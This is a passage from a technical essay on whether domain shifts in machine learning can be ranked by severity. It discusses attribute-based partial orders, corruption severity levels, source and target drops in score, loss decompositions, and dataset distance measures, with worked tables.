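| B | 0.6 | 0.1 | 10 | 25 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.4 | 18 | 12 |
| D | 0.7 | 0.5 | 27 | 33 |

C is worse than B for model 1, and the reverse is true for model 2. Both models have the same information about the domains, and neither ranking is a mistake. D must be the worst for both models because it is further from A than B and C are on both attributes.

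The losses come from a weighted sum,

$$L_m = \sum_{j=1}^{k} w_{m,j}\, d_j,$$

where $w_{m,j}$ is how sensitive model $m$ is to attribute $j$. With these numbers, B is worse than C whenever the weight on vocabulary is more than three-quarters of the weight on labelling. More generally, if each of two domains is further away on some attribute, we can always choose positive weights that make either one worse. We just put nearly all the weight on an attribute where that domain is further away. The partial order therefore contains exactly the comparisons that hold for every set of positive weights. Ranking the remaining pairs requires the weights, and those describe a model.

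With more attributes, fewer pairs of domains are comparable. If the attributes varied independently, the chance that one of two random domains was further away on all $k$ of them would be $2^{1-k}$, which is 1/2 for two attributes, 1/16 for five and 1/512 for ten. Real attributes often vary together, so more pairs than this should be comparable, but with a long list of attributes many pairs still won't be.

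The weighted sum also assumes that the effects add up. They may not even be proportional to the size of the change. *RobustCLEVR* (2023), for example, found non-linear relationships between the severity of image corruptions and models' performance. That could change the ranking of B and C, but D would still be worst as long as more change on any attribute never improves performance.

Interactions between changes are a bigger threat to the partial order. If two changes make each other worse, D is still the worst domain. But one change can also mask another, as when blur smooths out the grain in a noisy image. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) mentions this kind of masking and applies only one degradation at a time in its main experiments. In the invented example, suppose that masking reduces model 2's loss by 40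 points times the product of the two changes. Its loss on D falls from 33 to 19, but its loss on B falls only from 25 to 22.6. B is now worse than D, although D is further away on both attributes. So even the partial order is reliable only if we know something about how the changes combine.

### Do real models disagree?

If all models had similar sensitivities, the missing weights would matter little. We could measure them once and use them for everything.

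Plank's results give some support to this hope. She compared TnT, an older statistical tagger, with a neural network called BILTY. Across ten test sets, their accuracies had a correlation of 0.95, so a set that was hard for one was usually hard for the other. But the test sets ranged from more *Wall Street Journal* articles to text in other languages, and a correlation over such a wide range can hide disagreements between neighbours. Here are some of the neighbours, with BILTY in the version that reads whole words only:

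| Test set | TnT, % correct | BILTY, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Emails | 91.0 | 89.8 |
| Tweets (first sample) | 90.3 | 92.5 |
| Online answers | 90.1 | 91.2 |
| Danish | 35.3 | 37.9 |
| Swedish | 33.1 | 39.8 |
| Portuguese | 25.0 | 43.5 |

Of the three English sets, emails were the mildest shift for TnT and the harshest for BILTY. These gaps are small and would be weak evidence by themselves, but the order of the three foreign languages is also completely reversed between the two taggers, with larger gaps. Danish and Swedish are more closely related to English than Portuguese is, which fits TnT's order but not BILTY's. Both taggers had trained only on English, so the foreign languages are an extreme test. Both did much worse on every foreign language than on any English set, so only the order within each group depends on the tagger.

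The same shift can also harm one model and not another. *LaF* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of two image classifiers on iWildCam, a dataset of photographs from wildlife cameras. They scored similarly on the original test data, at 75.7% and 76.6%, but on the shifted data the first scored 76.8% and the second 65.3%.

### Going the other way

A shift from A to B can also do more harm than a shift from B to A. Suppose one website has equal numbers of book reviews and kitchen reviews, and another has only the book reviews. If a classifier is trained on the mixed site and tested on the book site, no review is more than twice as likely in testing as in training. By the bound with $\kappa$, the classifier's expected error can then at most double, provided the correct labels stay the same. In the other direction, half of the test reviews are kitchen reviews, which never occurred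 in training, so the bound no longer applies.

The two sites differ by the same amount whichever one comes first. Their Jensen–Shannon divergence is also the same in both directions because, as Ramesh Kashyap and colleagues note, it is symmetric. But the model changes, because one classifier learned from the mixed site and the other from books alone. In the invented example, A's vocabulary is still 0.6 away from B's, but the weights now belong to a model trained on B.

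When people rank domains from easy to hard, the order partly reflects what their models were trained on. Plank argues that newspaper text became the standard in language research largely because it was available. She suggests that if the field had started with social media, researchers might now see newspapers as the strange domain because of the odd language of their headlines.

### Attributes that nobody listed

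An experimenter could avoid the need for weights by finding domains that differ in one attribute and match in all the others. This is difficult with natural data, even when the attributes are known, because they tend to vary together. *DomainVerse* (Hou, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) used a game engine to make images of animals and vehicles with five attributes that could be set separately: two times of day, three seasons, five kinds of weather, three viewpoints and five levels of occlusion (how much of the object is hidden). These allow 450 combinations, but the dataset has only 390 because Hou and colleagues restricted snow to winter to keep the images realistic. The game engine could have shown the same snow in summer, but a photographer can't change the season and keep the snow.

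The attributes of text are also tied together, and fewer of them are visible. According to *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), it is difficult in natural language to isolate domain similarity, task similarity, task difficulty and what the model saw in pretraining. The researchers therefore built a synthetic dataset where they could vary each separately.

Researchers notice some attributes only when they look for them. Plank cites a comparison of newspaper and web text that found commands such as "call them first" about a hundred times as often in the web data. A study that matched the two for topic could still have attributed an effect of sentence type to the web. Plank also tested her taggers on reviews by people under 35 and over 45. Accuracy was about one point lower for the younger group, even though their reviews had slightly fewer unfamiliar words. The difference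 is small, but a study that matched the reviews on vocabulary would have missed its cause.

Researchers can fail to control even an attribute on the list. Makino, Geras and Cho (2022), in *Generative multitask learning mitigates target-causing confounding*, discuss a new test set for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Researchers designed the new set to mirror the original, but image classifiers did worse on it. The researchers had tried to match the share of annotators who agreed that each label fitted its photograph. A later analysis found that their estimates of this share were biased, so the two sets still differed. Makino and colleagues add that the share depends on both the photograph and its label, so selecting photographs by it can itself create a misleading link between the two.

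If researchers know about an attribute, they can measure it and discover errors it causes. But they can't match an attribute nobody has thought of, or include it in a weighted sum. One domain may therefore be further from the training domain than another on every listed attribute, and still be the less severe shift for a model that is sensitive to an unlisted one.

### Five levels of fog

Image corruptions seem to be an exception. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) applied 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur, fog and compression, to ImageNet photographs, each at five levels of severity. The resulting benchmark, ImageNet-C, therefore has an order of severity that doesn't depend on testing a model.

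Severity levels usually give a reliable order within one kind of corruption, where the photographs and their labels stay the same and only one setting changes. In *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, Zhang, Prasse and colleagues (2026) tested three image classifiers on ten kinds of corruption, four from ImageNet-C and six of their own, and accuracy fell as the level rose. But the level is a setting in a program, and a higher setting doesn't always mean a stronger distortion. Becker and colleagues measured how different the corrupted images looked from the originals with LPIPS, a learned measure. For the "elastic transform", which stretches small regions of the image, the values from level 1 to level 5 were 0.42, 0.51, 0.21, 0.33 and 0.40, so by this measure level 2 was the strongest and level 3 the weakest.

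Severity levels are comparable only within one kind of corruption, as Zhang and colleagues state. One classifier they tested was 70% accurate on clean ImageNet photographs. At level 3, its accuracy was 60% when a block of the image was covered and 30% with Gaussian noise. Even two kinds of noise can differ. In *SwordBench* (2026), Gaussian noise visibly hurt the image model CLIP from level 3, while shot noise (graininess caused by the discrete nature of light) did so from level 4.

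Replacing the levels with physical measurements still gives only a partial order. Zhang and colleagues measured how much each corruption changed the pixels and how well the image kept its structure. At level 3, fog changed the pixels more than Gaussian noise did, but noise damaged the structure more, so neither is the larger distortion on both measures. The classifier from the last paragraph was 46% accurate with fog and 30% with noise, but these accuracies depend on the classifier's sensitivities as well as on the images.

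Hendrycks and Dietterich knew that some corruptions are harder than others, and corrected for this with the errors of AlexNet, an early neural network for images. If $E^f_{s,c}$ is the error rate of network $f$ on corruption $c$ at level $s$, its corruption error is

$$\mathrm{CE}^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}.$$

This makes the scores easier to average, but the scale depends on the weaknesses of one network, AlexNet. SqueezeNet had almost the same error rate as AlexNet on clean photographs (41.8% compared with 43.5%), but its error was 3% lower than AlexNet's on fog and 34% higher on images with JPEG compression. If the scale had been based on SqueezeNet, compression would have counted as a harder corruption relative to fog.

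How corruptions rank by harm can also depend on the photographs. Zhang and colleagues tested one type of classifier for which JPEG compression at level 1 was the mildest of the four ImageNet-C corruptions on ImageNet, though only slightly. On CUB, a set of bird photographs to be classified by species, it was clearly the harshest, with 49% accuracy compared with 57% to 63% for the others. This may be because compression removes fine detail, which may matter more for telling two similar birds apart than for telling a bird from a bus.

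On ImageNet at level 5, the ten corruptions had the same order of harm for all three classifiers. However, the classifiers all used the same CLIP network to process the image, so they were likely to share its sensitivities. Even so, on the birds, the mildest corruption was fog for one classifier and a regular grid of missing pixels for the other two.

### Years and kilometres

Time and geographic distance can also be measured before any test, but a larger gap need not harm a model's performance more. A model trained on photographs of a street in daylight may do worse on photographs taken 12 hours later, when the street is dark, than on those taken 24 hours later, when it is light again. Seasonal changes can have the same effect over six and twelve months.

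The kind of change also differs from year to year. One year might bring new slang, the next a new group of customers, and the third a change in how the site collects ratings. *Seq-to-Final* (2024) imitates such histories with sequences of image datasets, where a step may add noise to the pixels, rotate images by an amount that depends on their label, or change the mix of subgroups within a class. Three steps of one type produce a different shift from one step of each type.

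Time orders domains by severity if every attribute that matters to the model keeps moving away from the training data. Later data are then further away on all of these attributes, so there is no need to weight one against another. Natural data seldom guarantee this, though steady growth in vocabulary might come close over a few years. Synthetic data can be designed to meet the condition. According to *Continuous Domain Generalization*, earlier studies of change over time varied only one factor, and if that factor moves steadily, elapsed time measures the size of the shift.

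Distance on a map is an even less reliable guide to the severity of a shift. Paris is much closer to London than Sydney is, but a classifier trained only on British reviews would probably do better on Australian reviews than on French ones. A hospital may use the same scanner model as one on another continent and a different model from one in its own city. Distance can still be useful where it affects the data directly, for example through climate in photographs of plants. Even then, moving north would change the climate by a different amount than moving the same distance east.

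Units of time and distance don't convert into each other. To decide whether a hospital 500 kilometres away is a more severe shift than the same hospital five years later, we would have to know what had changed in each case and how much a given model depends on it.

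## Why a fall in score does not measure the shift

Even if nobody can rank natural shifts by severity in advance, it is easy to rank them afterwards by how far a classifier's score falls, but the ranking holds only for that classifier, since another may be sensitive to different changes. For example, a classifier trained on book reviews can be tested on kitchen reviews and airline reviews to see where its score falls further. Even then, a fall on airline reviews may come partly from those reviews being harder to classify and only partly from the classifier having been trained on a different domain.

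### Two reference scores

Calderon and colleagues separate the two parts with three scores. Let $SS$ be the score of a model trained and tested on the source domain, $TT$ the score of one trained and tested on the target domain, and $ST$ the score of one trained on the source and tested on the target. Then

$$\text{source drop} = SS - ST, \qquad \text{target drop} = TT - ST, \qquad \text{in-domain difference} = SS - TT,$$

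and it follows that

$$\text{source drop} = \text{target drop} + \text{in-domain difference}.$$

The in-domain difference doesn't contain $ST$, so it would be the same even if no model were ever tested outside its training domain. But it is part of the source drop, the only drop most studies report.

Calderon and colleagues extend their thought experiment about domains A, B and C to all six shifts between them:

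| Shift | $SS$ | $TT$ | $ST$ | Source drop | Target drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 90 | 80 | 75 | 15 | 5 |
| A to C | 90 | 70 | 75 | 15 | −5 |
| B to A | 80 | 90 | 95 | −15 | −5 |
| B to C | 80 | 70 | 65 | 15 | 5 |
| C to A | 70 | 90 | 80 | −10 | 10 |
| C to B | 70 | 80 | 75 | −5 | 5 |

The first two shifts have the same source drop, but C is a harder domain, and that alone would lower the score by more than the fall seen from A to C.

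Calderon and colleagues name four scenarios after the signs of the two drops. A shift is "classic" if both are positive, as from A to B, and "no challenge" if both are negative, as from B to A. From A to C, only the source drop is positive, which they call "observed" because a practitioner would notice the fall in score. From C to A, only the target drop is positive. This "unobserved" scenario is the easiest to miss because the model's score rises by 10 points, although a model trained on A would have scored another 10.

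The average source drop and the average target drop in the table are both 2.5 points. They must be equal because each domain is the source as often as it is the target, so the differences in difficulty cancel out. The choice of reference therefore matters when a study covers only some of the shifts. For the three shifts to a harder domain, the average source drop is 15 points and the average target drop is 1.7.

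### Results from 14,000 shifts

To measure both drops on real data, Calderon and colleagues assembled seven language tasks with five or six domains each. Every domain within a task had the same amount of training data, so any of them could be the source or the target. They measured more than 14,000 shifts across 21 models. Twelve were small models fine-tuned on the source domain. The other nine were large language models, including GPT-4, prompted with only a few worked examples ("few-shot"). For these, a domain shift means that the worked examples come from a different domain than the test question. All 21 models date from 2023 or earlier, so their scores don't describe current models.

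For the large fine-tuned models, the average drop was 22 to 24 points in aspect-based sentiment analysis, which looks for opinions on particular features of a product or service. It was 2 to 3 points in ordinary sentiment analysis and about 1.5 or less in the other five tasks. (The tasks don't all use the same kind of score, so these averages are only roughly comparable.)

The next table shows how much of the variation in each drop the in-domain difference explains. The numbers are $R^2$ values, averaged over models, where 1 means that a straight line through the in-domain differences would predict the drops perfectly:

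| Task | Source drop, fine-tuned | Target drop, fine-tuned | Source drop, few-shot | Target drop, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis | 0.34 | 0.08 | 0.94 | 0.36 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 0.83 | 0.06 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| Aspect-based sentiment | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.99 | 0.55 |
| Question answering | 0.75 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| Question generation | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.25 |
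| Summarisation | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Title generation | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.34 |

In 12 of the 14 cases, at least 71% of the variation in source drops is associated with the difference in difficulty. The two exceptions are fine-tuned models on the two sentiment tasks, where the average drops were also the largest.

A high $R^2$ means that target drops vary little from shift to shift. Their size has to be measured directly. Suppose every target drop in some task were exactly 20 points. Each source drop would then be the in-domain difference plus 20, and $R^2$ would be 1, although every model lost 20 points by training in the wrong domain. Calderon and colleagues also warn against reading a high $R^2$ as proof that the shifts did little harm.

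Target drops were also usually small for few-shot models. If the domain of the worked examples made no difference, $ST$ would equal $TT$, so the target drop would be zero and the source drop would equal the in-domain difference. GPT-3.5 came close to this in aspect-based sentiment analysis. Its largest source drop was 37.0 points and its largest target drop was 2.4, so at least 34.6 of the 37 points would have been lost even with examples from the target domain.

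Target drops also varied less than source drops in every task. When each domain is equally often source and target, $SS$ and $TT$ have the same variance, and a line of algebra gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{source drop}) - \mathrm{Var}(\text{target drop}) = 2\,[\mathrm{Cov}(TT, ST) - \mathrm{Cov}(SS, ST)].$$

The target drop is the steadier measure exactly when a model's score in a new domain depends more on how hard that domain is than on how well the model did in its source domain. This was clear for fine-tuned models that judged whether one sentence follows from another, where the rank correlation of $ST$ was 0.82 with $TT$ and −0.28 with $SS$. It was less clear in ordinary sentiment analysis, where the correlations were 0.42 and 0.28.

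The classic scenario was the most common for fine-tuned models and made up more than half of the shifts in most tasks. For few-shot models, all four scenarios were common. If shifts had no effect, the three scores would fall in random order, so a third of the shifts would be classic, a third "no challenge", and a sixth each of the other two. Calderon and colleagues found a significant departure from these proportions in 13 of 14 cases. The exception was few-shot question answering, where the p-value of 0.004 is slightly above their corrected threshold of 0.0036, though they count it as significant too.

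"Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts" concludes that challenge sets, which researchers design to be hard for models, tend to make robustness look worse than it is. That is plausible for a challenge set that would be hard for any model, because the source drop then includes a large difference between the in-domain scores on the source and the target. But the paper's experiments used natural domains, so this conclusion about challenge sets is an inference. Some challenge sets, such as the "jump" test in SCAN, are easy for a model trained on similar cases, so their difficulty explains almost none of the fall in score. To know which kind of challenge set we have, we need a score from a model trained on such data.

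### Gaps that count gains as losses

Researchers still report the source drop alone. Harkare, Suresh Babu and Kulkarni (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Masking for Robust Cross-Domain Sentiment Classification*, measure a "generalization gap", which is the absolute difference between a model's source and target scores. The scores are F1, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms. They also publish the scores for every pairing of four domains, so we can work out both drops. For the language model BERT, fine-tuned on hotel reviews, they are:

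| Target domain | $TT$ | $ST$ | Source drop | Target drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon product reviews | 93.8 | 83.6 | 12.7 | 10.3 |
| IMDb film reviews | 91.3 | 73.0 | 23.3 | 18.4 |
| Tweets | 82.6 | 68.6 | 27.7 | 14.0 |

For BERT, tweets are the most severe shift when measured by source drop, but film reviews are the most severe when measured by target drop. The ranking also reverses for RoBERTa, a related model, with source drops of 21.8 for films and 25.8 for tweets, and target drops of 18.4 for films and 14.7 for tweets. About half of BERT's fall in score on tweets reflects the fact that tweets are hard even for models trained on them.

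Taking the absolute value creates a further problem. BERT fine-tuned on tweets scores 82.6 on tweets and 89.5 on hotel reviews. This improvement of 6.9 points counts as a gap of 6.9 points. (There is room for a real complaint here, since BERT fine-tuned on hotel reviews scores 96.3 on them, but the gap doesn't measure that.)

The problem also affects comparisons between training methods. When Amazon was the target and the models were trained on the other three domains, Harkare and colleagues' full method scored 91.4 on the source domains and 93.5 on Amazon. Group DRO, a rival method that trains for the domain where the model does worst, scored 91.1 and 94.4. Harkare and colleagues treat a smaller gap between source and target scores as better, so their method's gap of 2.1 points counts as better than group DRO's 3.3, even though group DRO did better on Amazon. They note that target scores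 exceeded source scores here and attribute this to the noisy tweets in the training mix, which lowered the source scores.

### A model trained on the target as a yardstick

*WILDS* (2020), a collection of ten datasets with natural shifts, argued for a reference score from the target domain before the term "target drop" existed. One of its examples uses photographs of wheat fields, in which a model has to find the individual heads of wheat. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, and crowded heads are harder to tell apart. A model would therefore score lower in such a region even if it had trained there.

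The fairest comparison would be with a second model trained only on the test region, but this would need as many labelled images as the first model, and none of the ten datasets had enough. Where possible, the researchers instead replaced part of the training data with the same amount of data from the test domain. On the wheat images, the ordinary model scored 77.1 in its training regions and 49.6 in the test regions, a drop of 27.5 points. The model with mixed training scored 63.3 in the test regions. Compared with that score, the ordinary model's drop is 13.7 points, about half as much.

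A reference from the target domain can also make a shift look worse. Another WILDS dataset has images of human cells from different batches of an experiment. The ordinary model scored 35.9% on its training batches and 29.9% on new ones, while the model with mixed training scored 39.8% on the new ones. The ordinary model's drop is 6.0 points when measured from its own score on the training batches, and 9.9 points when measured from the mixed model's score. The difference arises mainly because the new batches contained slightly fewer cells of a rare and difficult type. The mixed model is also an imperfect reference, since it has to fit both domains and may do worse than a model trained only on the new batches.

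Calderon and colleagues avoided the shortage of data by choosing domains with plenty of it. Outside a benchmark, people usually worry about a shift because they have few labels from the target domain. Suppose a classifier trained on 10,000 book reviews scores 88 on kitchen reviews. A classifier trained on 10,000 kitchen reviews might score 93, and one trained on 200 might score 84. The target drop is 5 in the first case and −4 in the second, although the book classifier and the kitchen reviews are the same in both.

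Wrong labels distort both drops. If a share $\eta$ of the labels in a two-way test are flipped at random, a classifier with true accuracy $a$ gets a measured accuracy of

$$(1-\eta)\,a + \eta\,(1-a) = \eta + (1-2\eta)\,a.$$

Suppose that 10% of the kitchen labels are wrong and all the book labels are right. A book classifier that is truly 95% accurate on books and 85% accurate on kitchen reviews will appear to score 95% and 78%, so the source drop is 17 points instead of 10. A kitchen classifier that is truly 95% accurate on kitchen reviews will appear to score 86%, so the target drop, from 86% to 78%, is 8 points instead of 10. The target drop is much closer to the truth, but only if the kitchen classifier learned well. If its training labels were also noisy, it may have learned less, which would shrink the target drop further or make it negative.

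Changes in the mix of labels can inflate the target drop as well. When Calderon and colleagues let the share of unanswerable questions vary between domains, RoBERTa-base's largest target drop rose from 5.0 to 24.4 points. Its largest source drop also rose, but by less.

Negative target drops show that the target-trained model isn't a performance ceiling, although some researchers treat it as one. *Robust Cross-Domain Generalization Using Unlabeled Target Data with Source-Domain Supervision* (2026), for example, calls such a model its "upper-bound baseline". Calderon and colleagues use an example from mathematics to explain how negative drops can arise. A collection of graduate-level problems may include a few easy ones. The collection may be too difficult for a model trained on it to learn even the basics, whereas a model trained on elementary problems can at least solve the easy ones. The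 elementary model then has a negative target drop, which reflects how poorly the graduate collection works as training material more than it reflects the elementary model's robustness.

A true ceiling would be the best score that any model could get on the target domain from the same inputs. If we call it $T^*$, then

$$\text{target drop} = (T^* - ST) - (T^* - TT).$$

The first bracket is how far the source-trained model is from the best possible score, and it can't be negative. The second is how far the target-trained model is from it. *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare* (2024) was able to use $T^*$ because its data came from a simulation with known probabilities. As the researchers increased the shift, the best possible score changed too, so the setting that controlled the shift also changed the difficulty of the task. With natural data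 nobody knows $T^*$. (Effective robustness uses a different reference again, namely the OOD accuracy that a model's in-distribution accuracy would lead one to expect.)

Medical statisticians have a partial substitute. They often score a model by its c-statistic, the chance that it assigns a higher risk to a patient who has the outcome than to one who doesn't. The c-statistic can fall at a new hospital just because the patients there are more alike. *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* therefore compares the observed value with two benchmarks. One comes from refitting the model on the new patients, much like $TT$. The other, which requires no second model, is the value to expect at the new hospital if the original model's risks were correct. If the observed value is lower than this, the model fits the new patients poorly. Whether a similar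 benchmark would work for a large neural network depends on how far we can trust its probabilities, which may also be wrong after a shift.

### Changed inputs and changed answers

Even with a perfect reference, we could not choose a remedy from the size of the loss alone. *CausalShift* (2026) points out that the same gap could come from a change in the inputs, which reweighting the training data might fix, or from a change in the relation between inputs and outputs, which may call for retraining. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) splits the loss into parts due to each kind of change.

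Let $R_S(x)$ be the model's expected error on input $x$ if the label comes from the source domain, and $R_T(x)$ its expected error if the label comes from the target. We can compare the two only for inputs that occur in both domains. Cai and colleagues therefore define a common distribution $C$, which gives most weight to inputs that are likely in both:

$$p_C(x) \propto \frac{p_S(x)\,p_T(x)}{p_S(x)+p_T(x)}.$$

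The rise in error from source to target is then the sum of three terms:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_C[R_S]-\mathbb{E}_S[R_S]}_{\text{more of the hard, familiar inputs}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_C[R_T-R_S]}_{\text{changed labels}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_T[R_T]-\mathbb{E}_C[R_T]}_{\text{rare or new inputs}}.$$

In practice, the method trains a second classifier to predict which domain an input came from. Inputs it can't classify confidently count as common to both domains and get the most weight. The method needs only enough labelled target data to test a model, not to train one, so it can be used where the target drop can't be measured.

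In their first example, a model predicts from census data whether a person has a job. When trained on data from West Virginia, it was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland. Changed labels accounted for 6.3 points of the drop, and the other two terms for 0.8 and 1.4, with standard errors of about one point. Cai and colleagues knew the cause because they had removed education from the inputs. People in Maryland are better educated on average, and education affects employment, so people who looked the same in the remaining data had different chances of having a job in the two states. A new model trained with education included, again only on West Virginia data, was 70% accurate in Maryland.

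In another test, a model trained only on people aged up to 25 was applied to the general population. Rare or new inputs accounted for 17.2 points of the fall in score, and the other terms were close to zero. When young people were merely overrepresented in the training data, familiar but hard inputs contributed more, and reweighting the existing data raised accuracy on the general population from 69% to 80%.

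Two models can also lose about the same amount for different reasons. Cai and colleagues used satellite images from different years and regions to compare ordinary training (ERM) with DANN, a method that pushes a network to represent both domains in the same way. They applied the decomposition to each network's internal features. ERM lost 7.4 points in total and DANN lost 7.0. All of ERM's loss came from changes in the features, while 5.3 points of DANN's loss came from a changed relation between features and labels. DANN had made the domains look more alike, as intended, but the same features no longer corresponded to the same labels.

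This decomposition doesn't isolate difficulty, so it doesn't replace the one by Calderon and colleagues. Suppose the employment records in Maryland were less accurate. The error would rise for people who look the same in both states, and the middle term would be positive. But the bad records would also raise the error of a model trained in Maryland, so the target drop could be zero. The method also applies only to scores that are averages over individual examples, so it can't be used directly on the F1 scores in either set of sentiment experiments.

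An average score may also combine a large loss for one group with a gain for another. *"Who experiences large model decay and why?"* (2025) therefore uses a similar split into changed inputs and changed outcomes, then checks whether either has caused a large loss in some subgroup. If so, it looks for the variables that could explain the loss.

The decomposition by Cai and colleagues is valid only if the domains share some inputs, and if they share only a few, it depends on those few. A classifier could tell most book reviews from kitchen reviews by a single word, such as "plot" or "blender". The overlap would then consist of reviews it couldn't place, like "Great gift, arrived on time", which probably give a sentiment classifier trained on books little trouble.

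## Whether a distance between datasets can supply the missing order

Measuring a drop in score, or splitting it into parts, requires testing a model on labelled data from the target domain. A distance between the source and target datasets might make that unnecessary. If airline reviews were further from book reviews than kitchen reviews are, we could call the airline shift more severe before testing any classifier.

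A distance between datasets can supply the missing order only if we can compute it without test results and it ranks shifts by the harm they do. Many distances meet the first condition, but none that depends on the data alone can fully meet the second, because the order of harm can differ between models, as it did for domains B and C in the invented example. Many distances also stay the same when the training and test domains are swapped, whereas the harm often changes. At best, we can hope for a distance that orders most pairs of shifts correctly for most models.

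### What the theory guarantees

The usual theoretical argument for measuring distance is a bound that Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues proved in *A theory of learning from different domains* (2010). It applies to classifiers that choose between two labels. Let $h$ be a classifier from some class $\mathcal{H}$, such as all the classifiers that a given network could represent, and let $\epsilon_S(h)$ and $\epsilon_T(h)$ be its error rates in the source and target domains. Then

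$$\epsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \epsilon_S(h) + \tfrac12\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S,T) + \lambda.$$

The first term is the ordinary error rate on held-out source data.

The middle term is the distance. Any two classifiers in $\mathcal{H}$ disagree at some rate on source inputs and at some rate on target inputs. Half the divergence is the largest gap between these two rates over all pairs in the class, and computing this gap doesn't involve labels.

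The last term, $\lambda$, is the smallest value of $\epsilon_S(h') + \epsilon_T(h')$ over all classifiers $h'$ in the class. It is small if a single classifier in the class does well in both domains.

The proof is short. Let $h^*$ be the classifier that achieves $\lambda$. In the target domain, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. Moving from disagreement on the target to disagreement on the source costs at most the middle term. And in the source domain the two can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. So

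$$\begin{aligned}
\epsilon_T(h) &\le \epsilon_T(h^*) + \Pr_T[h \neq h^*] \\
&\le \epsilon_T(h^*) + \Pr_S[h \neq h^*] + \tfrac12 d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}} \\
&\le \epsilon_T(h^*) + \epsilon_S(h) + \epsilon_S(h^*) + \tfrac12 d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}},
\end{aligned}$$

and the two errors of $h^*$ add up to $\lambda$.

This is an upper bound on the error, so it doesn't determine which of two shifts produces the larger error. Suppose a book classifier has a source error of 5%, $\lambda$ is 4% for both shifts, and the middle term is 0.2 for kitchen reviews and 0.4 for airline reviews. The bounds are then 29% and 49%, but the actual errors could be 20% on kitchen reviews and 10% on airline reviews.

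The middle term also depends on the class. A richer class contains more pairs of classifiers, so the largest gap can grow but not shrink. *NICO++* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2022) shows that when the class contains every possible function, its version of the distance for error rates equals $\tfrac12\int |p_S(x)-p_T(x)|\,dx$, which is 1 whenever the domains have no inputs in common. If no review occurs in two domains, kitchen and airline reviews are then both at the maximum distance from books, and the bound is above 100%. The distance can be more informative for a smaller class, but it is the same for every classifier in that class, so two classifiers with equal source error get the same bound, however different their sensitivities.

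Computing $\lambda$ requires target labels. If a second website had exactly the same reviews as the first but recorded every rating backwards, the inputs would match and the divergence would be zero. Any classifier that was right about a review on one site would be wrong about it on the other, so $\lambda$ would be 1. Without target labels, we couldn't distinguish this case from one where nothing had changed. Trying to shrink the distance can also increase $\lambda$. This may have happened to DANN on the satellite images, where the domains came to look alike but the same features no longer went with the same labels.

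Zhang and colleagues replace $\lambda$ with a direct measure of concept shift. Let $C$ be the covariate shift, measured much like the middle term. Let $K_{\min}$ and $K_{\max}$ be how often the two domains' labelling rules differ, counted on source inputs and on target inputs, with the smaller and the larger count kept separately. They prove a floor as well as a ceiling:

$$K_{\max} - C - \epsilon_S(h) \;\le\; \epsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \epsilon_S(h) + C + K_{\min}.$$

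More covariate shift raises the ceiling and lowers the floor. It therefore widens the range of possible errors without moving it in either direction.

They estimated these quantities for several image collections. PACS and DomainNet contain different styles of image, such as photographs and sketches, and NICO++, their own collection, has photographs of objects in different surroundings, such as grass or water. If we assume a source error of 5%, their estimates give the ranges in the last column:

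| Collection | $C$ | $K_{\min}$ | $K_{\max}$ | Possible target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 0.325 | 0.434 | 0.537 | 16% to 81% |
| DomainNet | 0.302 | 0.247 | 0.612 | 26% to 60% |
| NICO++ | 0.338 | 0.152 | 0.192 | 0% to 54% |

The ranges overlap too much to put the three in order. Even ranking them by concept shift alone gives no fixed order, because PACS has more than DomainNet by $K_{\min}$ but less by $K_{\max}$.

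### Two measures and one pair of shifts

In practice, researchers use distances that are easier to compute, such as the Jensen–Shannon divergence between word frequencies. It needs no labels, but it ignores word order, so "cheap, not good" and "good, not cheap" count as the same text.

Another way to measure distance is to train a classifier to tell the two domains apart. If its error on held-out examples is $e$, the distance is $2(1-2e)$, which is 0 when the classifier can only guess and 2 when it is always right. Ramesh Kashyap and colleagues list it as the practical substitute for the divergence in the bound. The upper limit is a problem because a single word like "blender" or "flight" identifies the domain of many reviews, so kitchen and airline reviews could both end up close to 2. The distance can also reflect harmless differences. If one website adds its name to the end of every review,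 the domains become perfectly distinguishable, though a sentiment classifier might lose no accuracy.

The two measures can also rank the same shifts in opposite orders. Suppose reviews consist of just three words, with these frequencies:

| Word | Book reviews | Kitchen reviews | Airline reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| great | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| slow | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| delayed | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

For kitchen reviews, the average of the two distributions is $M = (0.65, 0.35, 0)$. With logarithms to base 2, the Jensen–Shannon divergence from book reviews is

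$$\tfrac12\,(0.068 + 0.078) \approx 0.073.$$

For airline reviews, $M = (0.45, 0.45, 0.1)$ and the divergence is

$$\tfrac12\,(0.152 + 0.064) \approx 0.108.$$

Airline reviews are further away.

A domain classifier that is given one word at a time, drawn equally often from each domain, does best by choosing the domain where that word is more common. For books and kitchen products it is right $\tfrac12(0.5 + 0.8) = 65\%$ of the time, so the distance is 0.6. For books and airlines it is right $\tfrac12(0.5+0.5+0.2) = 60\%$ of the time, so the distance is 0.4, which puts kitchen reviews further from book reviews than airline reviews are.

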